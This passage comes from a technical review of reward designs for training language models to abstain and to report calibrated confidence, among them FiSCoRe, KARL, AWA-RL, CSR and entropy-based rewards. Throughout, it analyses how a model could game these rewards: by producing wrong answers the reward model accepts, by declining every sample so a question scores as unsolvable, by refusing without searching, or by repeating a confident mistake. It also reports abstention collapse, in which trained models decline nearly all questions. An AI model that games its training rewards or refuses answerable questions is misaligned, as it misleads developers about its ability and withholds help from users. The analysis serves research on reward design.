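The answering model can't change its predicted entropy by making its samples agree, because the prediction depends only on the question. It could instead learn to write wrong answers that the reward model accepts, since the reward model makes mistakes. Llama's reward model judged only 72% of answers correctly on NQ-Open, one of the three sets. The KL penalty limits how far training can move the model toward such answers, but it doesn't lower the reward they receive from the reward model.

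### Agreement for each answer

An entropy label treats every answer to a question alike, even if some are much more common than others. An and Xu designed their own method, FiSCoRe, to judge each answer separately. The model again marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". For a group of ten, let |Cᵢ| be the number of samples that share answer i's meaning, including answer i itself. The confidence reward is

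R_c = 1 if |Cᵢ| ≥ 5 and the mark is "sure"

R_c = 1 if |Cᵢ| < 5 and the mark is "unsure"

R_c = 0 otherwise

A second reward, R_a, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A third, R_f, is 1 if the response has the required format. In the main experiments, the total for a correctly formatted response was

R = R_c + 4R_a + 2R_f

For the ten answers about Australia's capital, the totals are:

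| Answer | Samples | Reward if "sure" | Reward if "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Sydney | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model earns more by keeping "Canberra" and withholding the other two. Now suppose it says "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" three times. "Sydney" earns 3 if marked "sure" and 2 if marked "unsure", while "Canberra" earns 6 if marked "sure" and 7 if marked "unsure". The accuracy reward still favors "Canberra", but it doesn't affect the mark, because a right answer gets 4 points either way. The mark depends only on whether half the samples agree, so training would make the model surer of "Sydney" and less sure of "Canberra".

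Judging answers separately can help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In one example, An and Xu asked both trained Llama models ten times for the name of Coca-Cola's juice business, and each gave the right answer six times. The GRPO-SE model marked five of those six "unsure", while the FiSCoRe model marked all six "sure" and the four wrong answers "unsure".

The overall results on Pararel are less clear. "Right" in this table is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly without declining.

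| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: F1_rel | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Llama-3-8B: F1_rel | Llama-3-8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not applicable | 44.1% | not applicable | 48.8% |
| Prompt with "unsure" examples | 80.2 | 35.8% | 69.3 | 41.9% |
| R-Tuning | 82.7 | 31.8% | 79.0 | 40.5% |
| SE-Tuning | 76.5 | 28.0% | 76.6 | 45.9% |
| GRPO-SE | 79.0 | 31.7% | 73.9 | 35.1% |
| FiSCoRe | 76.6 | 51.9% | 74.3 | 59.4% |

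GRPO-SE had a slightly higher F1_rel than FiSCoRe on Qwen, and the two were about equal on Llama. R-Tuning, which needs correct answers but no reinforcement learning, beat both methods. Few-shot prompting without any training also beat both on Qwen.

However, F1_rel gives no credit when a model learns to answer a question it used to get wrong. FiSCoRe raised Qwen's share of right answers from 44.1% to 51.9%, so Qwen learned to answer at least 7.8% of the test questions. GRPO-SE lowered the share to 31.7%. A user who wants right answers as well as few errors might therefore prefer FiSCoRe despite its lower F1_rel.

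Before training, An and Xu removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1. They say such questions would make the model abstain too rarely and give GRPO little to compare. With ten samples, this filter removes any question on which seven or more agree. It also removes the Canberra example, whose entropy is 0.90. At the start of training, the model therefore practises only on questions where its answers vary a lot. The filter keeps out mistakes that the model already repeats every time, but the model can still develop new repeated mistakes as training makes its answers more alike.

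A model can earn the full confidence reward, whether or not its answers are right, by giving varied answers and marking them all "unsure" or by repeating one answer and marking it "sure" every time. When An and Xu set the weight of the accuracy reward to 0, Qwen did the first. On TriviaQA, it marked nearly everything "unsure", so F1_abs was high and F1_ans was close to 0. The choice of training questions probably made this easier to learn, since many of the initial answers belonged to small clusters, for which "unsure" already earned the reward.

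Raising the weight of the accuracy reward, R_a, steadily improved F1_ans and F1_rel. But this reward can help only if at least one of the ten samples is right. When all ten are wrong, R_a is 0 for every answer, and repeating one mistake with "sure" earns as much as giving ten different mistakes with "unsure". Repeating one mistake with "sure" is worse for users, who would see a confident wrong answer.

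### Whether any sample is right

If developers have the right answers during training, they don't need agreement as a substitute. Gao and colleagues use correctness directly in KARL, their remedy for the abstention trap. For each question, the model gives eight responses. The question counts as solvable if any of them is right, and the rewards depend on the result:

| Group | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
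|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

The rule treats eight identical wrong answers the same as eight different ones, so a model gains nothing by repeating a mistake. Questions also don't need relabelling as the model changes. If training makes a question solvable, the reward for declining it switches from +1 to −1.

In groups with no right answer, though, GRPO still gives an abstention exactly the same advantage as under a fixed ternary reward. The new rewards therefore don't remove the abstention trap, and KARL relies on two training stages to avoid it:

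1. In the first half of training, half of the questions use the correctness reward and the other half use KARL's. Under the correctness reward, a group without a right answer has no effect.
2. In the second half, every question uses KARL's reward. This turns errors that persist into abstentions.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) supports this order with a simplified mathematical model of training. In it, a penalty for wrong answers can lead the language model to stop attempting questions before it learns to answer them well enough. If the language model starts far below the accuracy at which answering breaks even, it has to attempt questions more often, or learn faster, to avoid this. Delaying the pressure to decline gives it time to improve first.

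Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions and tested on others from the same set:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0.0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0.0% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
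| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

Both models gave more right answers and more wrong ones with KARL than with the ternary reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, Llama scores 26.0 points per hundred questions with KARL and 23.4 with the ternary reward, while Qwen scores 2.1 and 6.8, respectively.

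Gao and colleagues judge by a different measure, a "reliability score", on which KARL wins for both models. With shares T right, F wrong and U declined, it is

reliability = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

An and Xu point out a flaw in this score. On a set of unanswerable questions, a model that declines them all scores 0, while one that declines half and invents answers to the rest scores 0.25.

Most of KARL's advantage over the ternary reward seems to come from training in stages. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% of questions right and 14.0% wrong and declined the other 50.0%, close to its results with the ternary reward. With only the first stage, it got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. They didn't use a first stage with the ternary reward, which might do about as well as KARL if they had.

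The model also has to be declining some questions when the first stage ends. When Gao and colleagues used the correctness reward throughout that stage, Llama stopped declining and didn't start again in the second stage, because its samples contained no abstentions to reward. Training on easy questions had a similar effect. On questions Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, KARL's reward rarely favored declining, and the trained model declined only 0.5% of the test questions.

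*REIN* (2026), a related method, also bases its reward for declining on the results of the whole group, but it keeps abstentions in the samples differently, by initially including an explicit cue in the prompt about saying "I don't know". A second phase removes the cue but keeps the reward.

### How the solvability rule lowers the answering threshold

A single lucky guess makes a question solvable. If the model is right with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one right answer with probability

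1 − (1 − p)^G

For p = 10% and G = 8, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. So on a question that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten, KARL's reward scores declining as low as a wrong answer in more than half of the groups.

To find the answering threshold, suppose that the other seven responses in the group are all attempts. Answering earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, or 2p − 1 on average. Declining earns +1 only if all seven attempts fail, so its average reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering is better when

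p > (1 − p)⁷

which holds above about 20%.

| Chance of being right | Groups of eight attempts that count as solvable | Average reward for answering | Average reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| 10% | 57% | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| 20% | 83% | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| 30% | 94% | −0.40 | −0.84 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.00 | −0.98 |

At 10%, declining still earns more. But between 20% and 50%, KARL's reward favors answers that are more likely wrong than right, which the ternary reward would discourage. This may be one reason KARL produces more errors.

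The threshold also depends on group size, which developers usually choose based on cost. By the same calculation, the threshold is about 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of sixteen. Gao and colleagues' results fit this only in part. The share of questions Llama declined after training fell from 56.8% with groups of four to 40.6% with groups of eight, but was 42.2% with groups of sixteen.

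The threshold also depends on the model's own behavior. If only one of the other seven responses is an attempt, the threshold rises to 50%. If none is, declining always earns +1, and an attempt can at best equal it. A model could therefore game the rule by declining all eight times, which makes any question count as unsolvable and earns as much as answering correctly every time. Since all eight rewards are equal, GRPO would do nothing to change this. KARL's first stage makes such groups less likely but doesn't remove the incentive.

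*Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), which trains models to spend less computation on problems they can't solve, uses a similar rule to encourage attempts. Declining earns a small reward δ if no response in the group succeeds and incurs a much larger penalty if any does. According to the paper, this favors attempts more strongly than a fixed reward of δ for declining would.

### Fitting the reward to each question

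A gentler alternative is to lower the reward for declining gradually as the model's success rate rises. In *TIAR*, declining earns 1 if every attempt in the group fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed, which fits the formula 1 − 2p, where p is the success rate. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Answering therefore earns more than declining only when p is above 50%, the same threshold as with the fixed ternary reward. The sliding scale makes the difference between answering and declining larger but doesn't change which is better, which may explain why it had so little effect in *TIAR*'s own test.

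Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, developed a version called AWA-RL for search agents, models that look up documents before answering. These models have an extra temptation to decline, because a refusal takes far less work than a search with several steps. AWA-RL first measures how often an earlier version of the model, trained without abstention, answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is p, declining has a base reward of

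R_base = 1 − p^γ

with p set to at least 5%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make declining less attractive. For a question with a 50% success rate, declining earns 0.50 when γ = 1 and 0.13 when γ = 0.2.

An attempt earns p on average and declining earns 1 − p^γ, so answering is better when p > 1 − p^γ. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is about 25%. Zhang and colleagues instead place the balance point where p^γ equals 1 − p^γ, which implies a threshold of about 3%.

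A second part of the reward counters collapse by comparing the share of refusals in the current batch with the share expected from the success rates. The reward for declining falls towards −1 if the model declines too often and rises towards 1 if it declines too rarely. Suppose the expected share is 40%, the actual share is 70%, and a question's base reward is 0.3. The actual share is halfway from 40% to the maximum of 100%, so the reward falls halfway towards −1, from 0.3 to −0.35, which is less than the reward for a wrong answer.

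This protection seems to matter most for models with no earlier practice at searching. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, which sets the threshold at only 5%, the model declined 99.9% of questions. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it got 45.9% right and declined 24.6%.

Such a small reward could do so much damage partly because GRPO's division cancels out the reward's size in groups without a right answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports a similar failure in search agents with a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers, which sets the threshold at 9%. With the division, the model declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing restored the penalty's control over how often the model declined.

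In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searches. The table shows averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts. The training questions came from two of these sets. The thresholds do not account for the batch adjustment.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
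| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 40% | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 25% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 made about as many errors as a fixed reward of 0.2 but gave 4.1 more right answers per hundred questions. This advantage almost disappeared at stricter settings. With γ = 0.5, AWA-RL gave 1.5 more right answers and 1.7 more wrong ones than a fixed reward of 0.4. The experiment changed both the base reward and the batch adjustment, so its results don't show which helped.

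Like KARL, AWA-RL needs a correct answer for every training question. A model can't raise its reward for declining by failing on purpose, because the success rates come from an earlier version of the model. But those rates go out of date as the model trains. If a question's measured success rate was 5%, the base reward for declining it is 0.45 when γ = 0.2. If training then raises the model's chance of being right to 40%, declining would still earn more than answering.

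The model could also game the reward by declining without searching, since an immediate refusal receives the same reward as one that follows a thorough search. A separate reward for citing documents that support the answer discourages this. The batch adjustment also lowers the reward for refusals once they become too common, but it depends only on how many there are, not on whether the model declined the right questions.

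## Entropy as the target for the uncertainty a model states

RLCR compares each stated confidence with a single outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the target is noisy even when the confidence is accurate. If a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence, training compares that 60% with 1 six times in ten and with 0 the other four. Several groups have replaced the single outcome with a value computed from many samples, which varies less but may be consistently too high or too low.

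### One outcome or many samples

The simplest such value is the share of right answers in the rollout group. Ma and colleagues, who use it as half of DCPO's target, proved that this share is an unbiased estimate of the model's chance p of getting the question right. Its variance shrinks as the group size G grows:

variance = p(1 − p) / G

At p = 60%, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the average of eight has one of 0.17.

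The drawback is that every answer to a question gets the same target. Suppose the reasoning behind ten answers suggests that six each have an 80% chance of being right and the other four each have a 30% chance. The average is 60%, so training on the group's share teaches the model to state 60% for all ten. That is well calibrated, because about 60% of the answers are right. But a rule that withholds answers below 50% confidence would show all ten, including the four that are probably wrong.

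Stating 60% for all ten answers also makes the expected Brier score 0.06 worse than stating each answer's own chance of being correct. If the model can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct, stating 60% for all ten gives it the best expected score it can get.

Entropy adds a further source of error, because it is low for any mistake that the model keeps repeating.

Ma and colleagues tested the two halves of their target separately on five sets of mathematics problems. Single outcomes alone gave an ECE of 0.138 and an accuracy of 58.7%, the group's share alone gave 0.209 and 60.5%, and the mixture gave 0.128 and 60.8%. The group's share gave better calibration on the easier MATH-500 problems (0.038 against 0.068) but much worse calibration on the 2025 AIME (0.433 against 0.141).

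The reward is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so when the target is a single outcome, the best confidence to state is 0% or 100%. If the target is instead the share of correct answers in a group of eight, the best confidence for answers that are right 60% of the time is 62.5%, which is close to the truth. Single outcomes produced the lower average ECE despite this disadvantage.

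### From entropy to a stated probability

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state a probability of error derived from entropy. They used 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the original model, whose weights stay frozen.
2. Compute the von Neumann entropy of the answers from the similarities of their embeddings.
3. Convert the entropy into a probability of error t by Platt scaling, fitted on separate questions for which GPT-4o mini has marked the model's answers right or wrong.
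4. Show the model a question and an answer it gave earlier. It writes a sentence or two on why the answer might be right or wrong, then a probability u that it is wrong.
5. Reward the model for a value of u close to t.

The reward is

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 0.45, any stated uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.50 earns the maximum reward of 0.95, and a stated uncertainty of 0.70 earns 0.75. Scoring by absolute difference does less harm here than with single outcomes, because the target is a probability and rarely close to 0 or 1.

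Only step 3 needs known correct answers, so the 18,000 training questions don't need them. The training adjusts a small set of added weights. A developer can switch these off while the model answers, which leaves its answers unchanged. In use, the model writes one answer and one short reflection, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers to every question.

The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same two sets. The last column is the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the entropy target.

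| Method | ECE | AUROC | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.03 |
| No training, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.17 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.52 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Training with the entropy target gave half the calibration error of training with the Brier reward, but a slightly lower AUROC, as would be expected from a target that depends only on the question. When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy target is as low as it would be for a consistent right answer, whereas a Brier reward can teach the model to recognise the mistake.

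The gap in ECE is more surprising, since the Brier score is strictly proper and RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 with it on HotpotQA. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the gap. All 16 statements in a group concern the same answer and so share one outcome, as did the forecasts that the division made overconfident in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Jenane and colleagues describe their rewards as normalized within each group and report no test of the Brier reward without the division. Their result therefore favors entropy over one version of the Brier reward, on one model.

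### A target that notices conflicting answers

Shi and colleagues argue that a single answer can't reveal how uncertain a model is, because a model that picks option A 90% of the time and one that picks it 30% of the time can both produce an A. Only repeated sampling can distinguish them. A Brier reward can still teach the right confidence with one answer per question, because the noise in the outcomes averages out over many questions, though sampling more answers reduces the noise for each question.

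The paper also explains why the usual measures make weak targets. The share of samples that agree with the most common answer can take only as many values as there are samples. Semantic entropy stays the same when answers within a cluster become more or less alike, then jumps when one answer moves to another cluster. These jumps matter less than the paper suggests, because training adjusts the uncertainty the model states, and the reward changes smoothly with that number whatever the target is.

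They find a more serious fault in kernel entropy. Suppose 20 samples give 20 different numbers, but the embeddings give every pair a similarity of 0.95. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.95 and the other 19 are 0.0025 each. The entropy is only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, although at most one of the 20 answers can be right. A model trained on this target would learn to express high confidence in such answers.

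SAGE's kernel multiplies the similarity of two conflicting answers by c, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.8. In this example, the similarity falls to 0.76 and the entropy rises to 0.40. Setting c to 0 would raise the entropy to 1, but when they tried this on MATH-500, the trained model stated an uncertainty of 0 for every problem. They attribute this to the target's range being too narrow, but their figures are hard to reconcile with the published formula. Lowering c makes conflicting answers less similar, which can never reduce the entropy, yet the average target fell from 0.47 at c = 1 to 0.19 at c = 0.

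To train on the target, they use a method called Group-Uncertainty Preference Optimization (GUPO). It computes t in advance from 20 answers by the original model. During training, the model gives eight responses to each question, each with a stated uncertainty uᵢ, and each statement gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−(uᵢ − t)² / T) / Σⱼ exp(−(uⱼ − t)² / T)

where T controls how strongly the weights favor the closest statements. The update makes each statement more likely in proportion to its weight. It applies only to the tokens that express uncertainty, so it doesn't directly train the answer.

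They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way with four different targets. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Target | Reported ECE | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.252 | 54.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.247 | 54.0% |
| Kernel entropy | 0.227 | 52.0% |
| SAGE | 0.031 | 65.0% |

The ECE column probably measures how well the stated uncertainty matches the group's target, rather than calibration in the usual sense, which compares it with correctness. Shi and colleagues describe their evaluation this way, and the numbers fit. The MATH-500 model trained with c = 0 expressed certainty in every answer, but fewer than two thirds of its answers were right, so its ECE against correctness should have been well above 0.3. The reported figure is 0.18, close to the average target of 0.19. An ECE of 0.031 would then mean that the model learned to reproduce SAGE's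 number accurately. It could do that even when its answers were wrong, and Shi and colleagues warn that a model may be "stable but wrong".

The accuracy column does depend on whether answers are correct, and SAGE leads it by 11 points. (The paper defines this column by a confidence threshold of 50%, but the figures fit accuracy on the most confident 50% of questions.) On MATH-500, SAGE scored 74% on the same measure, and semantic and kernel entropy each scored 72%, a difference of one problem in fifty.

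### Confidence before and after reasoning

A target for the question suits a model that has seen only the question. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, build on this by having the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it states p_pre, its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it states p_post, the chance that this answer is right. With c as the answer's outcome and s as the share of the group that is right, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

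R = c + 1 + [1 − (p_pre − s)²] + [1 − (p_post − c)²]

where the 1 after c is the reward for the format. In one example, the model gave itself an 80% chance on a problem about the spread of flu. It found that no whole number fitted, answered 14 anyway, and lowered its confidence to 30%. The answer was wrong.

Training everything at once failed because p_pre soon settled on a handful of values. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group of responses to the same question. These responses share the target s, so their rewards for p_pre differ little, while their rewards for c and p_post differ a lot. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained p_pre alone for the first 400 of 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps on a 30-billion-parameter model.

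They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same 30,000 mathematics problems without GRPO's division. The table gives ECE and AUROC on similar problems, using p_post for CALIBER.

| Confidence stated | Target | 7B: ECE / AUROC | 30B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | single outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 |
| After answering | group's share | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.787 |
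| After answering | half of each | 0.059 / 0.780 | 0.027 / 0.811 |
| Before reasoning | group's share | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.023 / 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | matched to position | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.022 / 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model's calibration, but on the larger model it did only about as well as RLCR and the mixed target. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results, so all these figures somewhat overstate performance.

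Using the group's share after answering did less harm than the theory might suggest. On the smaller model, it ranked answers better than using single outcomes did. A likely reason is that problems differ greatly in difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem is separates many right answers from wrong ones.

Before reasoning, the larger CALIBER model's question-level confidence averaged 94% on responses that turned out right and 91% on those that turned out wrong. After answering, its confidence averaged 87% and 65%, respectively. A rule that withheld answers based on the earlier estimate could hardly have separated right responses from wrong ones.

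Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. For the 7B model, this made little difference on familiar problems. ECE was 0.024 with the targets swapped and 0.028 with them matched, and AUROC was 0.790 and 0.806, respectively. For the 30B model, swapping raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 and lowered AUROC from 0.797 to 0.739. Some of that gap may come from the training schedule, because the swapped version spent 400 steps on its warm-up and 100 on the full reward, while the 30B CALIBER model spent 100 on its warm-up and 400 on the full reward.

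### Training agreement to track correctness

All these methods leave the model's answers mostly as they are and train it to describe them. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead change the answers, so that agreement between them is a better sign that they are right. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), doesn't use stated confidence, which they distrust because it varies between samples that say the same thing. For example, a model trained with RLCR gave the right answer "Take It Easy" several times, with a different confidence each time.

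For answer j, let Qⱼ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let aⱼ be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The reward is

R = Qⱼ + λ[Qⱼaⱼ + (1 − Qⱼ)(1 − aⱼ)]

A right answer earns more if other samples agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. With λ = 1, the ten answers about Australia's capital earn:

| Samples | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
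|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Sydney 10 | none given | 0 | none given |

In the second row, the common mistake gets the lowest reward, so training makes the model give it less often. An and Xu's agreement reward would have made the model more confident in it. In the last row, every answer gets the same reward, so GRPO provides no training signal and doesn't correct a mistake the model always makes.

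Without the correctness reward, the term in brackets can favor wrong answers. If one answer in a group is right and all the others are wrong in different ways, the right answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on this term alone, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%. With the correctness reward added, the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones while λ is below 1. By the end of training, λ is 1.2 and the right answer again scores lower, though such groups should be rarer by then.

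The method samples 16 answers and converts their semantic entropy SE into a confidence of e^(−SE). The confidence is 1 if all the answers agree and 1/N if N different answers are equally common. The table shows results on HotpotQA without the source paragraphs, for models trained on the same set. "Declined" is the share of responses in which the model itself abstained.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Declined |
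|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.705 | 12.6% |
| | correctness reward | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.809 | 5.3% |
| | CSR | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.913 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 23.6% | 0.305 | 0.841 | 0.3% |
| | correctness reward | 25.5% | 0.301 | 0.837 | 0.3% |
| | CSR | 24.4% | 0.115 | 0.926 | 0.1% |

CSR cut the calibration error by more than half on both models and improved the ranking, but its accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with the correctness reward. CSR also had a better AUROC (0.692 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen) than RLCR, but that comparison is uneven. RLCR was trained with source paragraphs that it didn't get in the test, and its AUROC is based on whether one answer is right, while CSR's is based on whether at least half of 16 answers are right.

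Like other entropy measures, CSR's confidence describes the question and not any one answer. It also takes a lot of computation, since comparing 16 answers in pairs requires 120 judgments per question. For short answers, counting shared words can replace the language model that makes these judgments. On HotpotQA, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

### Whether these models decline

Jenane and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence but didn't test refusals. Shi and colleagues come closest to such a test by reporting accuracy on the most confident answers, which is the accuracy that would result if a rule withheld the rest.

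Yu and colleagues tested such a rule. They withheld the answers the model was least confident about first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over every level of coverage. On HotpotQA, this average was 0.469 for Qwen trained with CSR and 0.445 with the correctness reward. For Llama the figures were 0.506 and 0.502, so CSR's much better ranking barely made up for its lower accuracy.

On their own, the CSR models almost never decline, and Yu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Llama's own abstentions fell from 12.6% of responses to 0.1%. The reward probably caused much of this drop. It treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and when several samples in a group give that answer, they count as agreeing, so each earns less than a wrong guess that no other sample repeats.

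Training a model's stated confidence can also make it decline more often. When Yu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Rewarding Doubt, which rewards only the stated confidence, the share of HotpotQA questions it declined rose from 0.2% to 34.5%.

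## When entropy itself is rewarded or used to weight learning

Some training methods use entropy or confidence for purposes other than teaching a model to decline. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, separates methods that use the model's certainty as the whole reward from those that keep a correctness reward and use entropy to adjust it. Both kinds of methods can change the signals used to decide when to decline.

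### Rewarding certainty alone

Certainty is attractive as a reward because measuring it requires no right answers. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which rewards each response with the negative of its average token entropy:

R = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. If the model answered with a single token and no reasoning, this reward would give GRPO no training signal, because the entropy at that token is the same whichever token the model picks. When the model reasons first, the entropy of its answer depends on the reasoning. Some chains of reasoning end with Canberra at 60%, while others end with one city at nearly 100%. The update makes the second kind more likely, whether or not the city is right.

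On five sets of mathematics and science questions, RENT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding only correct answer formatting raised it to 52.8%, as did a random reward of 0 or 1, so about a third of the gain required no information about certainty.

For most of these sets, the model trained on the test questions, but not their answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward on only three of six models, and by more than one point on only one, Mistral-7B.

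Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Suppose the vocabulary held only Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving 0.09 from Melbourne to Sydney leaves Canberra at 0.6, but entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.72 nats and self-certainty rises from 0.24 to 0.92.

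After training with Intuitor on MATH problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-3B got 61.2% of MATH-500 right, compared with 54.4% before training and 63.6% after training with the correctness reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the correctness reward lowered it to 8.5%.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, dropped the reward and used gradient descent to lower the average token entropy on a single question. Ten steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests from 29.2% to 51.1%. Training uses no answer, but selecting the question requires known answers, because the method picks the question whose success rate is closest to half. With identical settings, average scores differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds, and the team chose a sampling temperature at which this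 spread produced higher peak scores.

After about ten steps, entropy kept falling, but accuracy fell too. When the team applied the method to a model already trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%.

The same process can cause both the gains and the losses. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it says "Canberra" six times in ten, moving all its probability to its most common answer raises accuracy from 60% to 100%. If it says "Sydney" six times in ten and "Canberra" three times, the same change lowers accuracy from 30% to 0%. Average accuracy across questions rises if the most common answer is right often enough. But entropy falls to 0 in both cases, so a developer can no longer use it to decide which answers to withhold.

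### What longer training does to certainty

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom co-wrote the Intuitor paper, followed this process for longer in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and compared four certainty rewards, including RENT's and Intuitor's, with an ordinary reward for programs that pass their tests.

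The certainty rewards worked at first. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that the ordinary reward reached at step 100. Accuracy then leveled off or declined under all four certainty rewards, and it fell furthest with self-certainty, to 9.3% by step 200. The table shows how the responses changed. "Trajectory entropy" is the average negative log probability of the tokens the model wrote.

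| Measure | Early in training | Step 100, ordinary reward | Step 100, certainty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

The model raised its certainty by cutting its reasoning short and repeating itself. Intuitor had made Qwen2.5-3B's responses longer, but that model hadn't started out writing thousands of tokens per problem.

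Certainty rose for both right and wrong programs, so it separated them less well than after training with the ordinary reward. Removing the accuracy reward from An and Xu's method had led a model to mark nearly everything "unsure". Certainty rewards push in the opposite direction, but they also make the resulting signal less useful for judging whether an answer is right.

Switching to the ordinary reward helped only if it happened early. After 50 steps with self-certainty and 40 more with the ordinary reward, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as training with the ordinary reward from the start. After 105 steps with self-certainty, it reached only 12.0%. A short period of self-certainty training could therefore save some of the work of writing tests, but it didn't produce a better model than the ordinary reward alone.

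### Using entropy to weight learning

Other methods keep the correctness reward and use entropy or confidence to decide how much each response should count. In *GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GTPO does this for every token and GRPO-S for whole responses. If Hᵢ is the average token entropy of response i, the GRPO-S rewards are

reward if right = β₁ + β₂ × Hᵢ / (mean of H over the right responses)

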